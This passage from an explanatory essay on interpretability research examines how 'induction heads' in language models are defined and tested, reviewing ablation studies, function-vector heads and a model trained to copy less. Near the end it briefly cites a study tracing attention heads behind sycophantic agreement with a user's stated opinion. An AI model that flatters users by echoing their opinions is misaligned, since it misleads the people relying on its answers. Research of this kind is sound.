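Feucht and colleagues then disabled each group by replacing its output with an average. In Llama-2-7b, disabling the concept heads made the model worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but not at verbatim copying. Disabling the token heads ruined its ability to copy nonsense but largely preserved its performance on tasks that depend on meaning. The model could still copy English words in both cases, presumably because either group can copy them. With 32 token heads disabled, it began to paraphrase sentences it had been asked to repeat. Two other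 models behaved similarly, but the results for disabling token heads in Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

This result supports Variengien's warning that the scores miss heads that matter for processing context, but it counts somewhat against the fallback hypothesis. If the heads that best copy random tokens mainly did richer processing, disabling them should have damaged translation more than it did. The experiment does not rule out the hypothesis, because it covered only a few word-list tasks and other heads may have compensated.

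The results also seem at odds with the translation head in Anthropic's model, which scored 0.85 on prefix matching. Word length may partly explain this. When a word is a single token, its first and last tokens are the same, and Feucht and colleagues found a weaker separation between the two groups on such words. Some heads also attended to both positions. In OLMo-2-7b, several of the strongest concept heads had scored highly for token copying earlier in training, so concept heads may develop from token-copying heads.

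### Choosing between several continuations

Scores on repeated random tokens also don't measure how heads differ when a token has several possible successors. A sequence of 25 tokens drawn from tens of thousands will almost never contain the same token twice, so each token almost always has the same successor when the sequence repeats. In real text, "the" may precede dozens of different nouns, and an induction head has to select among them.

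In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) selected induction heads with the usual random-token test and then evaluated them on a harder problem. They arranged a small set of tokens into several blocks, each in a different order, and shuffled many copies of the blocks together. The token "c" might come before "a" in one block and before "b" in another, so a head could attend to the right successor only by using the wider context.

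In every model they examined, some heads learned to do this as the text went on. These adaptive heads were in later layers, while static heads in earlier layers never learned. The same difference appeared in English. After a passage about San Antonio and San Francisco, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to complete a sentence about liking the city with the Alamo. At the final "San", an adaptive head attended more to "Antonio", while a static head attended about equally to both cities.

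In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) had seen similar behavior in the same model when they repeated a line from Shakespeare seven times. When they scrambled the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it.

All of these heads still attend to tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current one, so their differences fit Olah's idea of a description that is too narrow better than the idea of a fallback. The differences also show that two heads that pass the same test can differ greatly in how they depend on the rest of the model. When Saanum and colleagues disabled a head in Qwen2.5-1.5B that attends to the previous token, an adaptive induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right context.

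## What goes wrong when the definitions are run together

Variengien's complaint about how people introduce induction heads amounts to a complaint about this argument:

1. Researchers have worked out the two-head circuit behind induction heads.
2. Induction heads may account for most in-context learning in large models.
3. So researchers may already know the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large models.

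Statement 1 uses the mechanistic definition and statement 2 the behavioral one. Both statements could be true and the conclusion false, because a head in a large model might find and copy the right token through a different mechanism. The conclusion follows only if we also assume that high-scoring heads in large models use the two-head circuit.

### Evidence for the missing premise

Olsson and colleagues stated a version of this premise as a hypothesis. They proposed that large models contain circuits with "the same or similar mechanism" as the heads in small models, and that these circuits match approximately instead of exactly, which the known circuit could do if it worked on more abstract features.

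Olsson and colleagues also extrapolated from small models. Every model with more than one layer went through the same abrupt change early in training, formed high-scoring heads during it, and ended with about the same amount of in-context learning. They reasoned that if large models worked differently, at least one of their measurements should have shown it, and none did. But most of those measurements concern loss or behavior, and two models could give similar results on them while doing induction through different circuits. They rated this argument as only "analogy" and offered an alternative explanation. Larger models have more heads, so other kinds of composition may form during the same change and together matter more than induction.

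Against this support stands their admission that they could not yet reverse-engineer induction heads in any model with MLP layers.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) gives more direct evidence for one model, GPT-2 small. It computes from the weights how strongly each head can read what each earlier head writes, using the composition score that Elhage and colleagues had meant to compute. Five heads counted as induction heads by their behavior, and all five had their strongest K-composition link with the same previous-token head, as the missing premise predicts. The map shows which connections the weights permit, but not how much the model uses them.

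Wang also measured how much these heads contribute to the drop in the model's loss between a block of random tokens and an exact copy of that block. Freezing the five heads' outputs at their averages removed 60.8% of the drop. Freezing a group of 30 heads that the map had placed together, including the five, removed 94.7%, while freezing random groups of the same size typically removed about 2%. Freezing most of the other 25 heads one at a time had almost no effect. So even in GPT-2 small, the high-scoring heads have the expected connection but don't account for all the copying.

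### Does the circuit guarantee the behavior?

In a footnote, Variengien infers the converse, that every mechanistic induction head is also a behavioral one. This holds by design for the idealized circuit, because a head that matches and copies in this way passes both tests.

In a trained head, the term that does induction is only one part of the attention score, and other terms may outweigh it. A head might match only certain kinds of token, such as surnames, which a random sequence would rarely contain. A head can also match correctly without copying. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, examined the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in each of two models with a billion parameters. Two of the ten made the correct token less likely in the normally trained model, and six did in the other, which was trained in a way that discouraged copying.

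Variengien's mechanistic definition includes copying, so these heads, which suppress the attended token, don't meet it and don't refute the footnote. They still matter to anyone who identifies the circuit by its wiring alone, because a link from a previous-token head can explain where a head attends but doesn't guarantee that the head promotes the attended token.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

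The term "in-context learning" in Statement 2 is also ambiguous. It can mean either that loss falls at later tokens in the context or that a model can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which is called few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues measured the first, as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

The loss measure rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during the abrupt change in training. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token, on a geometric average, about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. After the change, a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters had nearly the same score. Nobody would expect those two models to be equally good at learning a task from examples, so the measure must miss much of what people usually mean by in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues also found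 the constant score strange. They traced most of the large models' advantage to the first ten tokens of a text, before the measure begins.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" separately grades the evidence that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, as the paper defines it, and the evidence that they contribute most of it.

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
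|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Contribute most | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal grades come from ablations. The researchers removed one head at a time from small models and found that almost all the in-context learning in the attention-only models came from induction heads. Removing a head of another kind usually raised the in-context learning score. They attributed this to damage to the model's ordinary predictions, which left more tokens that in-context learning could help predict.

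Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs because the effects of removing heads aren't additive. As Olsson and colleagues pointed out, an MLP layer might normally use two heads but work reasonably well with one. They ran no ablations on their full-scale models, where a complete set would have taken a lot of compute. The evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models was therefore correlational, and it was stronger for the abrupt change than for the end of training.

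### Ablations on few-shot tasks

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran ablations on larger models and measured few-shot accuracy directly. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix matching and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

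In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters (X H X H) and "Bar" if they were random. In another, it had to tell fruit–animal pairs from furniture–profession pairs. The table gives accuracy after ten examples. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
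| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, words | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, words | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Removing about ten of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads destroyed most of its ability on the letter task. It also hurt performance on ordinary language tasks. When the model classified sentences as subjective or objective, removing the same heads eliminated 63.8% of the benefit it got from examples, while removing random heads eliminated 11.8%.

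The researchers then left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that an induction-like pattern would produce, such as attention from a colon to the labels that had followed earlier colons. With this attention blocked in 3% of heads, accuracy on the letter task fell to 58.7% in Llama and 61.2% in InternLM2. The drop shows that the heads matter because of where they attend, but it does not show how they select among the labels. Half the earlier colons came before "Foo" and half before "Bar", so a head that matched on the colon alone would not favor either label. The two-head circuit therefore cannot solve this task by itself, and whatever these heads contribute must depend on information beyond the matching colon.

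Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, found a similar collapse in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing as few as three high-scoring heads cut the model's recognition of letter patterns by about 75%. The model also began to produce broken output, so some of the drop may reflect general damage to the model.

### Function-vector heads

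Heads with high induction scores might matter for few-shot tasks because of something other than induction. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares them with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of a task, such as naming a country's capital. To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt took each head's average output on prompts with correct examples and inserted it into prompts with shuffled answers. A head got a high function-vector score if this made the right answer more likely.

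They studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. Seven models had no head in both groups, and the overlap in the others was between 5% and 15%. The scores were still correlated, and in most models the heads in one group ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other group's measure. Ablating induction heads could therefore also remove some function-vector heads.

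When Yin and Steinhardt ignored the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, in line with Crosbie and Shutova's result. When they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy considerably. On the loss measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size.

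The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them for their effect on few-shot tasks but selected induction heads by their attention to random tokens. They did use separate tasks for selection and evaluation. Because the comparison spares heads that belong to both groups, it also doesn't show whether those heads work by induction.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for models that add layers during training or reuse them. In all three models tested, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. For ordinary prediction, the damage from removing induction heads kept growing over a context of 4,096 tokens, and in two of the models it eventually exceeded the damage from removing function-vector heads.

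### Training a model to copy less

Ablation shows which heads a trained model uses, but induction heads might also help a model learn other abilities during training. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training that later fell. They never saw a function-vector head turn into an induction head, and they conjectured that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

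Sahin and colleagues tested whether few-shot abilities need induction to develop. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text, but for one of them, called Hapax, they ignored the loss on any token that completed a repeated sequence of two or more tokens. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens and removed most of the incentive to copy. Hapax's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

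Hapax also did worse than the ordinary model on nearly all tasks whose answer appears in the prompt. But on tasks that require a new answer, such as translating a word, its ability emerged at about the same time as the ordinary model's. When no example contained the target answer, the two models showed a statistically significant difference on 28 tasks, and Hapax did better on 26 of them.

The loss measure, however, improved abruptly in the ordinary model and seemed to get worse in Hapax. When the researchers counted only tokens that copying could not predict, the abrupt improvement disappeared and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. So the abrupt improvement that Olsson and colleagues observed seems to consist largely of learning to copy. The experiment weakens the case that induction is the foundation of few-shot learning, but it doesn't show that few-shot learning can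 develop with no induction at all, because Hapax kept some prefix matching.

Statement 2 is therefore well supported if in-context learning means copying repeated text, less well supported if it means all of the fall in loss, and poorly supported if it means doing few-shot tasks that require new answers.

### Which heads count

Researchers still use the term "induction head" in different ways. Crosbie and Shutova identified induction heads by prefix matching alone, and so did *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), which used a repeated sequence of 1,000 common tokens. Doan and colleagues defended this practice by citing evidence that copying ability is spread across nearly all heads and so does little to distinguish induction heads. But some heads in Hapax and its ordinary counterpart suppressed the token they attended to, which is a reason to check copying anyway.

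*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) selected the top 2% of heads in each layer by a copying score. This selection presumably includes heads in the first layer, which cannot be the induction head in the two-head circuit.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They had found ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry a user's stated opinion, and wanted to know whether these were just induction heads copying the opinion. They counted a head as an induction head only if it exceeded the 95th percentile on both prefix matching and copying. Only 7 of the model's 1,024 heads qualified, and none of the ten opinion heads were among them.

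By construction, about 51 heads exceed each cutoff. More heads exceed both than the two or three expected if the scores were unrelated, so the scores tend to go together. But more than 40 heads that pass on prefix matching fail on copying. A researcher who used only the prefix-matching cutoff would count about seven times as many induction heads in the same model.

### What each definition lets a researcher predict

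Chan explains in a companion post why a field might want both kinds of definition. A behavioral definition is easier to check and can be used before anyone understands the mechanism. For example, people could identify fire by its heat and color even while they wrongly believed that burning released a substance called phlogiston. A correct mechanistic definition is harder to establish but lets researchers predict more, including how a component will respond to somewhat different data and what removing it will do.

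Under the mechanistic definition, ablating the previous-token head should stop the induction head from finding its target. Under the behavioral definition, which doesn't mention earlier heads, ablating a high-scoring head should make the model worse at copying, though other heads may compensate. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) removed the single highest-scoring head from each of several small models and measured the effect on copying, which was clear in three models but weak or statistically insignificant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP block in the same layer did comparable or greater damage, although a block is a much larger part of the model than a head.

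A researcher who knows the circuit can work out which new texts will make it fail, such as one where a familiar word has a new successor. Olsson and colleagues noted that in a small model, researchers can tell from the weights what the heads should do, without running them. Even there, such predictions are only as good as the explanation of the circuit, and tests using causal scrubbing showed that the minimal circuit was incomplete. A high score on repeated random sequences supports a prediction about other such sequences, but further tests are needed to learn what the head does on ordinary prose.

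The behavioral definition is better for comparing models, because anyone can run the same test on any transformer, as long as the procedure and cutoff stay the same. But a high score could come from pointer arithmetic or from a more complex arrangement, so researchers still have to trace the circuit in each model.

Nanda's separate terms, "induction circuit" and "induction head", would prevent some of the confusion, but researchers don't use them consistently. Crosbie and Shutova explain in a footnote that they mean "behavioural induction heads" but drop the adjective for simplicity, and that a true induction head needs mechanistic verification. Saldaña Ulloa selects heads by score, tests them on copying, and concludes that "induction circuits" are causally involved in in-context learning. Nanda's distinction helps only if writers reserve "circuit" for models in which someone has also traced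 the earlier heads.
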